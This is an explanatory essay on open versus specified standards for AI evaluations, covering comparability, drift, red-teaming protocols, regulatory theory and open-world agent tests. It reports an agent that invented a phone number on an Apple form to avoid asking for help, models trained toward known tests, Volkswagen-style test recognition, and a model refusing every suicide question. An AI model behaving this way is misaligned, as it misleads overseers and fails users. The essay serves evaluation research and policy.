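# Open and specified standards in AI evaluation: comparability and drift

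## What an evaluation standard fixes and what it leaves to judgement

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and scoring its responses. AI developers run evaluations before they release a model. Outside companies and research groups also run them, and several governments have set up institutes to do so. Some evaluators want to rank models, while others want to know whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack and therefore needs stronger safeguards.

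An evaluation standard is the set of requirements that an evaluation procedure has to meet. In a specified standard, the authors name the tests, the scoring rules or the pass mark before anyone runs the evaluation. In an open standard, they state an aim or a quality, such as "state-of-the-art testing", and the evaluator chooses the tests, the scoring or the pass mark. Which works better depends partly on whether results stay comparable under each, and partly on who exercises the judgement that an open standard allows. Most real standards mix the two, so it helps to first separate an evaluation into its parts.

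### The six parts of an evaluation

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides a capability evaluation into seven elements: the target, the task, the system under test, its inputs, the judging of its outputs, the measurement, and the analysis of the results. This scheme ends with the analysis, but a safety evaluation usually goes further because somebody has to act on the result. For standards, a more useful division has six parts: construct, task set, elicitation, grading, threshold and decision.

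The construct is the capability or tendency that the evaluator wants to measure but cannot observe directly. For example, Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains that an evaluator can count how many mazes a system solves, but has to infer its "maze-solving ability" from that count and the difficulty of the mazes. A test can also not measure its construct at all. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, in part because dogs cannot read.

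The task set is the questions or assignments that the model receives. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and other help the evaluator uses to draw out what the model can do. It includes the harness, which is the software that presents the tasks, manages the model's tools and records its answers. Grading turns each answer into a score. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model, and often works from a rubric (a written list of criteria). The threshold is the level at which a policy or law requires a response, and the decision is that response.

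Whoever writes a standard can specify each part or leave it open. The wordings below are invented.

| Part | Specified | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Unaided completion of software jobs that take a skilled engineer two to eight hours | "Autonomy" |
| Task set | Fifty numbered tasks on a fixed list | Tasks that the evaluator considers relevant |
| Elicitation | One prompt, one harness, three attempts per task, a fixed computing budget | "The best elicitation available" |
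| Grading | A solution counts if it passes every automated check | Experts judge whether the work is usable |
| Threshold | At least half of the tasks solved | "Close to" the level of a junior engineer |
| Decision | No release until the listed security measures are in place | "Appropriate" measures |

The rows are largely independent. A regulator could fix the grading and leave the elicitation to the evaluator, or fix the tasks and leave open what follows from a high score. A standard can also fix a row only partly. The threshold "at least half of the tasks solved", for example, doesn't specify how to combine repeated attempts at a task. A model that solves every task in exactly one of its three attempts scores 100% if one success per task is enough, 33% if the evaluator averages over attempts, and 0% if most attempts have to succeed. *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from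 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that the way of combining attempts changes what the evaluation measures, so evaluators should document it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used both fairly specific and fairly open wordings. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes one of the company's evaluation reports, which set a warning line at a success rate of at least 50% on a suite of five tasks. Anyone with the tasks and the scoring method can check whether a model has reached that line. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, the test was whether a model's capabilities "fall sufficiently far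 below the Capability Thresholds". The policy gave no number for "sufficiently far", so the company's staff had to judge it.

Neither example is entirely specified or entirely open. The comment also quotes an earlier passage in which Anthropic described its five tasks as examples and placeholders, and expected them to change substantially. The commenter concludes that the threshold applied to a whole class of tasks and that the five were only a sample. The 2025 wording was open, but it came with a fairly definite decision. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, upgrade its safeguards and carry out a follow-up assessment.

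### Rules and standards in law

Legal scholars have argued over much the same choice for decades. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates it with driving, where a limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule and a duty to go "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, defines the difference purely by timing: lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply because they are hazardous, while a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide afterwards which substances those are. Rules therefore typically take more work to write and less to apply, as Kaplow (1992) had argued earlier in *Rules Versus Standards*.

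Whether criteria are set in advance is separate from how precise they are. Lawmakers write a tax code in advance, and it is far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax a person ought to pay. In evaluation, "half of these five tasks" is a very coarse rule, while a panel of experts with an open brief might examine thousands of outputs or a single chart.

The wording also doesn't settle how open a standard is in practice. Kaplow notes that if everyone expects an adjudicator to rely on a particular government study of dangerous substances, the situation is almost the same as under a rule that incorporates the study. Similarly, an instruction to use "suitable benchmarks" would be close to a specified standard if every evaluator chose the same benchmark. Korobkin describes movement in both directions. Part of a standard becomes a rule when a court finds an unheated apartment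 uninhabitable because an earlier court did so, and a speed limit starts to work like a standard when judges excuse speeding often and unpredictably.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to the regulation of advanced AI and call the open end "principles". One of their principles is that advanced systems should be safe and secure, while one of their rules is that developers must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before release. That rule requires an evaluation but specifies no tasks, grader or pass mark, so it is still very open as an evaluation standard. The paper also gives a tighter version that requires developers to follow a set protocol.

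Schuett and colleagues also differ from Kaplow, who has an adjudicator supply the missing content after the event. They have the regulated company interpret the principle first, when it decides how to comply, and the regulator then check the result. This seems closer to AI evaluation, where developers often test their own models.

Kaplow acknowledges a further limit to the analogy. He analyses laws that steer behaviour through the prospect of a later penalty. He writes that the analysis needs changes where the decision governs future conduct, as with a licence, because the precision of the judgement then directly affects what happens next. An evaluation before release looks more like a licensing decision than a negligence trial.

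The terms "open" and "standard" have different meanings in different fields. To a lawyer, "specified standard" is nearly a contradiction, because lawyers would call it a "rule". To an engineer, a standard is a published technical norm, which can be very specific. In computing, an "open standard" is a specification that anyone may read and implement, regardless of how much it leaves to judgement. Anthropic's "AI Safety Level Standards" are sets of safeguards, not tests. In evaluation, a standard is "open" if the evaluator's judgement supplies the tests, the scoring or the pass mark, whether the text is public or secret.

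### Comparability

Two results are comparable when a difference between them reflects the models rather than how evaluators tested them. Comparability between models means that the higher score belongs to the more capable model. Between evaluators, it means that two teams testing the same model get the same result, apart from chance variation. Over time, it means that a score of 60 in November indicates the same capability as a score of 60 in March.

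A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

observed score = capability + effect of the procedure + effect of the grader + chance

Capability is the score the model would get on average under an agreed reference procedure and grader. Without such a reference, capability has no definite value. The effect of the procedure is how much the actual tasks, prompts, tools and computing budget raise or lower the score. The effect of the grader is the grader's leniency or severity. These two effects correspond to the distinction that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws between generating outputs and evaluating them.

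Chance is the gap between one run and the average of many runs under the same conditions. Burden writes R(π, μ) for the response of a system π on a task instance μ, expressed as a number, and defines performance as its expected value, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. The chance term for a single task is then R − ψ. The other three terms are part of ψ, so an evaluator who repeats a test many times can estimate performance very well but may still be wrong about capability.

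In a hypothetical comparison, Model A is stronger than Model B. Model A's evaluator used a plain prompt and a strict grader, while Model B had a carefully tuned prompt and a lenient grader.

| Term | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60 | 52 | +8 |
| Effect of the procedure | −6 | +5 | −11 |
| Effect of the grader | −3 | +2 | −5 |
| Chance | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Observed score | 50 | 60 | −10 |

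The weaker model comes out ten points ahead. If both models are tested with B's procedure, each score contains the same +5, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and A leads by 61 to 60. If both are also graded by B's grader, the grader term cancels too, and A leads by 66 to 60. The remaining error of two points is chance, which does not cancel because it differs from run to run. Halving its typical size takes about four times as many independent runs. Evaluators cannot eliminate it by setting the "temperature" to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. Outputs still vary, as the Network notes, for instance because of how providers batch requests.

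The errors cancel only if the same procedure has the same effect on both models, which it may well not. If the shared prompt was tuned for B and happens to confuse A, it can still add 5 points to B's score and take 6 from A's, which brings back the 11-point error even though everyone followed identical instructions. The Network therefore wants scoring always to be comparable, but treats the uniformity of prompts and settings as dependent on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know the most that each model can do may need to prompt them differently.

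A shared procedure also helps less with applying a threshold than with ranking models. Suppose the threshold in the example is 55, so that A's true capability is above it and B's is below. If both models are tested with B's procedure and grader, they score 66 and 60, and both pass. If both are tested with A's procedure and grader, they score 50 and 44, and both fail. The ranking is right each time, but a safety policy with a fixed threshold depends on which models pass. A threshold of 55 is meaningful only with the procedure and grader it was chosen for.

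### Drift

Drift is an unannounced and uncorrected change over time in what a result means. In the equation, the effect of the procedure or the grader changes while the name of the test stays the same. Suppose a grader marks three points too low in March and two points too high in November. A model whose capability has not changed will appear to have gained five points.

Chance also moves scores from month to month, but its effects average out over many runs. Averaging doesn't remove drift, because a thousand runs in November would all carry the same two extra points. A constant difference between evaluators is a separate problem. If one laboratory always marks three points lower than another, their scores aren't directly comparable, but each laboratory can still compare its own scores over time, and adding three points to the lower-marking laboratory's scores would make the two sets comparable.

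An announced revision openly changes what a score means. The Network recommends version numbers that distinguish major redesigns, smaller additions and bug fixes, so that readers can trace any result to the exact test behind it. To compare scores across versions, evaluators also need an anchor set of tasks, outputs or models that they score again under each new version to see how much the revision alone changes the scores.

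Drift can have several causes. Graders may change their criteria as they see more outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. The company that hosts a model may change its software or settings, and the Network warns that such changes can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. Test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, and this contamination can raise scores without any gain in the capability being tested.

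An evaluator can check for some of this by rescoring old outputs and rerunning the old model. If a grader scores the March outputs again in November and the average shifts by more than chance would explain, the grader has changed, since the outputs are the same. If the grader is consistent but a new run of the old model gets a different score, the likely cause is a change in the procedure or the hosting. Neither check would detect contamination, because it affects the new models, not the old one.

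## The case for naming the test in advance

Most people who want specified standards start from a complaint about current practice, which is that developers publish safety results that nobody else can compare or check. Their argument has four premises:

1. Decisions about AI models need comparisons.
2. Comparisons need a shared procedure.
3. People who exercise judgement after they have seen the results can bend it towards the outcome they want.
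4. A test named in advance lets outsiders check whether a developer kept its commitment.

Different authors defend different premises, and the economics of law adds a separate argument about cost.

### Decisions need comparisons

Developers generally interpret a safety score by comparing it with something else. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a laboratory assembles a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, scores the model's responses, and compares the results with those of earlier models or with a threshold. Regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight, so an unsound comparison undermines the decisions based on it.

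Some decisions don't need a comparison, though. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer has something to fix regardless of how other models behave. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) distinguish benchmarks from open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for failures and change their methods as they find new attacks. Red teaming is better for discovering failures, but without a defined way of sampling prompts, testers can't use it to estimate how common those failures are. The case for specification therefore applies mainly to ranking models and applying thresholds, and much less to finding new problems.

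### Comparisons need a shared procedure

Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack gets a model to misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are "apples-to-oranges". They draw an analogy to medicine, where nobody would accept that a new treatment is better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one, however large the trial.

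Equally basic mismatches occur in AI safety research. Suppose two teams test the same attack on the same model, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success. The team that tries each prompt once will report a success rate of about 10%. The team that tries each prompt ten times, and counts the prompt as a success if any attempt works, will report about 65%, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Ulurmak and Kurban find that organisations differ in their protocols, their assumptions about the attacker, the number of attempts they allow, their graders and their reporting. They list six things that a safety protocol has to state before anyone can interpret its results:

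- which behaviour counts as harmful or prohibited
- what access the attacker has, for example to the model's weights or only to a chat window
- how many attempts the attacker gets, and when the attempts stop
- who or what judges the responses, and how partial compliance counts
- how much the safeguards reduce the model's usefulness, including refusals of harmless requests
- which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which system prompt, settings and tools

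Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Two different tests could in principle meet both conditions, and the researchers do not conclude that everyone should run the same test. Their argument supports defining precisely what a rate measures more strongly than it supports adopting one common benchmark, although a common benchmark makes the conditions easier to meet.

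### HarmBench and what followed

*HarmBench* (2024) was an early attempt at a common protocol for safety. It is a benchmark for automated attacks on language models and for the models' ability to refuse harmful requests. The paper found that earlier evaluations lacked breadth, comparability and robust metrics, and the benchmark was designed to provide all three. The first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench as having a stated threat model, a classification of harmful behaviours and a reproducible scoring pipeline. HarmBench also included a grader, an AI model trained to approximate human judgements of whether a response was harmful. In terms of the six-part division, it specified the task set and the grading.

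Ulurmak and Kurban credit the benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT with standardising important parts of safety evaluation, but they found no protocol covering several dimensions of safety that developers applied consistently across the leading models. Studies that build on these benchmarks still differ in whether they use single prompts or long conversations, whether they count the best of several attempts, and whether they measure excessive refusals, so naming a benchmark apparently leaves these choices open. Developers also have a growing number of standard test suites to choose from.

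More recently, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has drafted guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) welcomes the draft as a step towards standardisation but warns that if evaluators test models only through a programming interface and score only accuracy, they will miss how consistently the deployed product answers, which sources it uses and whether its safety mechanisms hold.

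That warning is one version of the general objection that a specified test can measure the wrong thing precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately silly definition of unsafe behaviour: any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Evaluators could apply this definition with perfect consistency and learn nothing about safety. More realistically, Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that when developers fix the set of harms in advance, no attacker working within that set can find a harm they left out. In a current open-weight model, he found that non-English prompts elicited harms that English benchmarks missed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general capability. A developer can then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

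A defender of specification can reply that open standards have blind spots too. An English-speaking team free to choose its tests might also forget to test in Hindi, and outsiders would be less likely to notice because they would have no fixed list to check. When someone finds a gap in a named test, its developers can publish a new version that covers it.

But new versions fix only the gaps that somebody has found. They also make results harder to compare over time unless the authors keep an anchor set and, as Ulurmak and Kurban add, the rules for generating items and the calibration of their difficulty. Gaikwad thinks that finding the gaps requires evaluators who work in different settings from the developers, and he doubts that current evaluation practice will produce such evaluators. If he is right, a revision by the original authors could easily miss the same gaps. The reply shows that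 specified tests can be corrected, but not that anyone will correct them in time.

### Judgement after the results are in

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores "around 50%" on a test of cyberattack skills. The evaluators have four reasonable ways to run and score the test, and these give 44%, 48%, 51% and 57%. If they choose one after seeing the results, a team under pressure to release the model can find good reasons for the procedure that gave 44%, and may well believe them. Requiring them to choose beforehand prevents this, because their choice can't depend on the results. Researchers in other fields pre-register their studies for the same reason, publishing their methods and planned analysis before they collect data.

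El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that auditors must be able to inspect the tests, thresholds and grading logic, because these are part of the evidence that a developer has complied with its obligations. Without records of them, they write, accountability declines into "informal judgment and retrospective justification". They also observe that regulators require evaluation but mostly leave its technical content to industry, which they consider a reasonable response to a fast-changing field. Their paper therefore supports keeping a record of the test more clearly than it supports having a regulator name one.

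Policy groups tend to focus on who exercises the judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy organisation, complains that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the last two years. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), ARI calls for mandatory federal standards and a "rules-based approach to controlling AI deployment". Developers would contribute expertise, but the government would have final authority to set the standards.

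ARI also wants to limit officials' discretion. It describes how the Trump administration in June effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, which in ARI's view amounted to licensing without a licensing law. It wants a clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a deployment, and penalties that do not depend on political whims. An official who wants to block a release can also interpret an open standard to justify doing so.

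ARI's conditions do not name a specific test. They require testing and red teaming before release but leave the content to later rules. In the six-part division, ARI mainly wants to specify the decision and to take control of the other parts away from developers. That control matters because naming a test early does not help much if the developer picks an easy one. A developer could also run several tests privately and then publicly commit to the one its model passes. Naming the test in advance prevents after-the-fact adjustment only if the people who name it don't already know the result, which is more likely if they are independent of the developer.

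### Checking whether a commitment was kept

If a developer promises not to release a model that scores above 50% on a named test, and then releases one that scored 60%, outsiders can say that it broke its promise. They would struggle to show that it broke a promise to test "appropriately". When Anthropic dropped a pass mark it had set in 2023, critics could cite a specific commitment, though people dispute what that commitment covered.

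Outsiders still have to trust the 60% figure unless they can rerun the test. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench. A reader needs the set of prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rubric and the version tested to evaluate this claim, but developers typically report only the summary figure. Vishwarupe and colleagues see this as part of a wider "evidential inversion", in which the claims that matter most for release are the ones outsiders are least able to reproduce.

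Even a comparatively open release can omit information that outsiders need to check it. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues count a technical report, a risk assessment and two independent evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report and relied substantially on internal methods for its capability evaluations, so outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues do, however, credit Anthropic with using a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents for one evaluation so that others could reproduce the result.

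Publishing everything, including the exact questions and the pass mark, would let a developer train its model on the questions or do only what the test requires. Schuett and colleagues list this box-ticking attitude among the main weaknesses of specific rules, along with the rules' tendency to go out of date.

The usual answer to the first kind of box-ticking is to keep some test items hidden. A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, as long as they don't leak. Ulurmak and Kurban note that outsiders can't audit hidden items either. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Authors would publish their test materials where this is safe. Where publication would create a material risk, they would show the materials to confidential reviewers and publish a summary. If even confidential review is impossible,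 they could still describe the result, but couldn't use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. The same arrangement could work for hidden test items, although the public would then depend on the reviewers instead of checking for itself.

Keeping test items hidden does not prevent a developer from dropping its tests for anything that isn't on the list. Whether a specified test makes such a developer safer depends on what it would have done without one. A careless developer might test more than before, while a careful one might test less because it treats the legal minimum as sufficient.

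### When a named test pays for itself

Specification also has an economic justification. Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write but less to apply, so a rule is more worth writing the more often people use it. His comparison includes the effort people spend working out what the law requires of them.

For an evaluation, let W be the cost of writing a specified standard and *a* the cost of each use. Let V and *b* be the corresponding costs for an open standard, and n the number of uses. The specified standard is cheaper overall if

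W + n × a < V + n × b

Since a specified standard costs more to write and less to use, this is the same as

n > (W − V) / (b − a)

Suppose the specified standard takes 400 working days to write, and each evaluation under it takes 20. The open standard takes 40 days to write, but each evaluation takes 80, because the evaluators have to choose and defend their tests and the regulator has to review those choices. The two standards take the same total time at (400 − 40) / (80 − 20) = 6 evaluations.

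| Number of evaluations | Specified standard, total days | Open standard, total days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 460 | 280 |
| 6 | 520 | 520 |
| 20 | 800 | 1,640 |

The result depends on how evaluators behave under the open standard. If they copy one another's choices and the regulator accepts them, each evaluation might take 40 days instead of 80. The break-even point would then rise from 6 evaluations to 18.

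How long the test lasts also matters, because n stops growing once the test is obsolete. This can happen when every leading model scores near the maximum or when the questions have leaked into training data. With eight evaluations a year, the test in the table needs nine months to break even. If it lasts two years, it supports 16 evaluations and requires 720 days of work in total, against 1,320 under the open standard. If it lasts only six months, it supports four evaluations and requires 480 days, against 360. The economic case for specification is therefore weakest in areas where models improve fastest.

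Revisions can recover the time invested in a standard if they take much less work than the original. If a new version takes 120 days to write and each evaluation still saves 60 days, two evaluations make up for the time spent on the revision. Writing a review date into the standard makes revision more likely, but it doesn't help between reviews. If the questions leak at the end of March and the next review is at the end of December, six of that year's eight evaluations will use a compromised test, although each will still take only 20 days.

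The inequality leaves out the harm from a wrong answer, which for a dangerous model could far outweigh any number of working days. It also leaves out a benefit Kaplow emphasises, that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out in advance how it applies to them. A developer that knows the test and the pass mark can run the test during training and start work on safeguards months before release. Under an open standard, it may not learn until the end that the regulator considers its safeguards inadequate.

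## The case for leaving the standard open

Supporters of open standards usually concede that outsiders can check a named test more easily, but they worry that nobody yet knows which tests to name. They argue that risks and test methods change faster than anyone can rewrite a standard, that the people closest to a model know best how to test it, and that developers train towards any test they can anticipate. They add that some of the most important findings come from unplanned probing.

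### Tests that go out of date

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) names five popular benchmarks, including the programming test SWE-bench, that have had successors within two years. When a more capable model exposes a fault in a benchmark, its developers may need months to publish a new version, and then have to rerun older models on it. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". A law that had named those evaluations would now require tests that provide little information about the strongest models.

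Test methods change as well as difficulty. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that safety tests built on single prompts can miss how models behave in real use, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reports. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the intent. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and react to each answer. The tested model fails if any response is inappropriate. A standard that listed only single prompts would miss this problem, even if the list were long and often updated.

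However, a standard could name the simulation method instead of the prompts, and a legislature could leave that choice to an agency that can act within weeks. Rapid change is a good reason to keep tests out of statutes, but a weaker reason to keep them out of documents an agency can easily amend.

### Who knows how to test a model

The argument from expertise is mostly about elicitation. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers have better access to technical talent and know which techniques work on their own models. Since models may need different prompts, a regulator that prescribed one prompt and one set of tools would probably underestimate what some models can do. For a dangerous capability, underestimating is worse than overestimating.

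However, this expertise in getting the best performance out of a model gives a developer no special authority to set the threshold at which help to a would-be attacker becomes too much. Outsiders can also contribute tests. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had run their internal safety evaluations on each other's models, so each company faced tests it had not chosen. But each outsider was a rival laboratory with much the same expertise, and the models they tested were already public.

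### Training towards the test

Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Developers now train models on large numbers of automatically scored tasks, which increasingly resemble benchmarks. Hiding the test questions is therefore only a partial safeguard, because a developer can train on similar ones. As an example of gaming a rule, Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions while the test was running.

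Training towards a poor safety test can also make a model worse. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need support.

An open standard avoids these problems only if the developer can't predict the test. A developer that chooses its own tests knows them better than anyone, and Business Standard notes that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. The argument from expertise is a reason to let the developer choose the tests, but the argument from training is a reason not to. One way to reconcile them is to have outsiders choose the tasks and let the developer help with elicitation.

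### Open-world evaluation

The best evidence for unplanned probing comes from what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations, which give an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) a long, messy, real-world task. The task typically involves live services and would take a person days or weeks. Evaluators run only one or a few such tasks. They may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the capability they are testing, such as a CAPTCHA, and they study the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score. An evaluation doesn't need all of these features to count as open-world.

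For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. They gave the agent a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts, told it that it was being evaluated, and checked on it daily. They decided in advance that the main criterion would be whether the app was published.

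The agent built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received.

By the main criterion the agent passed, but its logs contained things that the criterion did not cover:

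- When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for help. The researchers noticed only later, and suspect that their instructions encouraged this, because they had told the agent it would be judged on avoidable requests for help.
- Of the roughly $1,000 that the run cost, only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.
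- Without any prompting, the agent reorganised these checks and cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and Apple's reviewers let it through. The accompanying essay, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, warns that app stores might soon receive thousands of automated submissions.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't cleanly rank models. Suppose one agent completes a task in 80% of attempts and another in 50%. If each runs once, the better agent comes out ahead only 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), the worse agent does so 10% of the time, and they tie 50% of the time. Comparisons over time are also less reliable, because an agent that takes the same test a year later can find more information online.

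Supporters of an open standard accept this weakness because they think standardisation is one reason benchmarks fail to measure real-world capability at the frontier. They also want to know what an agent can do at best, with enough money and some help, since a feat that is expensive and unreliable today may soon be common. A single success shows that a feat is possible, though not how often an agent would achieve it.

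A follow-up, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. An automatic check that the code ran would have missed that difference. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors might favour approaches like their own.

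Testing on live services can also cause harm. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. Evaluators may therefore be least free to run open-world tests on the most capable models, where a surprising result would matter most.

### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues offer the fullest argument for beginning with open standards in regulation, in a 2024 paper revised in August 2025. They place requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles to specific rules, and choose a point on it for each requirement separately.

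They first ask how specific a requirement should be allowed to get. If experts understand the risk poorly, or don't know what would reduce it, a principle is usually better. A need for legal certainty favours rules. Where companies' interests conflict with the public's, they recommend either rules or considerable oversight. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. The answer depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose incentives fit the purpose, and whether a higher body can supervise the one that fills in the details.

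How specific a requirement should be depends on the safety practice. Requirements to report information about models can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for. Requirements for model evaluations and red teaming should stay fairly abstract for now, because the science behind them is new and changing quickly. The most abstract law would require "adequate methods" for testing a system. A slightly more specific one would mention evaluations and red teaming, list the kinds of capability to test, call for independent third parties to be involved, and require developers to consider the results in deployment decisions. Schuett and colleagues advise against much more detail than that even in voluntary technical standards, which are normally the most specific documents.

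This freedom would come with close supervision. Regulators would need access to information and the power to correct bad practice. Before release, they might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Third parties would test models and audit whether developers follow their own policies. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build up their own expertise.

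Schuett and colleagues argue that the system should become more rule-based as good practices emerge and regulators learn more, but they don't specify when a requirement is ready to become a rule. Their historical example also went in the opposite direction. US nuclear regulators started with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents. Unlike AI regulators, they began with more expertise than the industry.

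### The assumptions in 2026

Schuett and colleagues named three assumptions in the original abstract and list seven in the revised paper. They write that more rules might be preferable if any of these assumptions is wrong.

| Assumption | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still plausible, since developers' own evaluations have caused incidents |
| Many safety practices are new | Less true of automated tests, still true of most other kinds |
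| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mixed: companies ran several early open-world tests, but a largely academic team defined the method |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Well supported |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Uneven: some public bodies have expertise but no regulatory powers |
| Regulators can judge practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful for elicitation |
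| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | Plausible for the largest companies |

Evaluation practice is most settled for automated tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published shared guidance for them, but it doesn't cover red teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps its users, or open-world evaluations. This suggests that automated tests are ready for more specific standards than the other methods are.

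There is now more evidence that developers' incentives are a problem. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026. Robinson thinks that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lies deeper than specific rules or laws, in the companies' culture. He is only one former employee, but his job gave him an unusually good view of the evidence. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which is likely to add commercial pressure. In Anthropic's defense, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, points to costly decisions such as delaying its Mythos model, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

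Schuett and colleagues admit that poor incentives don't clearly favour either approach. A company that would interpret a principle in its own favour might also look for loopholes in a rule. But poor incentives make it risky to adopt an open standard before anyone can supervise it.

Regulators' lack of expertise is a problem for the argument, even though some public bodies have relevant skills. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, helped write both the open-world paper and its follow-up, but the institute isn't a regulator and can't block a release.

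Schuett and colleagues reply that judging a company's practices is significantly easier than prescribing them. That is probably true of a security plan or a reporting procedure. It is less convincing for elicitation, because a low score could mean either a weak model or a weak test. Often the only way to find out is to test the model harder. That takes much the same skill and access as designing the test, so a regulator that can't design a good test may also be unable to judge a company's.

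### When the developer decides what is adequate

The main objection to an open standard is that a developer can run almost any test and call it adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's current policy is designed around flexibility and a "strong argument". He concludes that the policy rests mainly on trust, since the company can change it at any time. Legal phrases such as the EU's "state of the art" raise a similar worry.

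Supporters answer that oversight and a duty to give reasons take the place of the missing rule. Suppose a developer gives its model one attempt at each of 100 cyberattack tasks and reports that it solved 12. Under an open standard with no supervision, the developer could stop there. If it has to give reasons, it must explain why one attempt is enough when a real attacker could keep trying. A regulator that finds the explanation weak can ask for ten attempts per task.

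For this to work, the regulator has to see more than the final score. Kapoor and colleagues' recommendations for open-world tests are a useful guide to what developers should disclose: what the test was meant to measure, when and why people intervened, the full logs, and the cost. The International Network asks evaluators who adjust a test while running it to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Developers should also give their main reasons before they see the results, for the same reason they should choose a scoring method beforehand.

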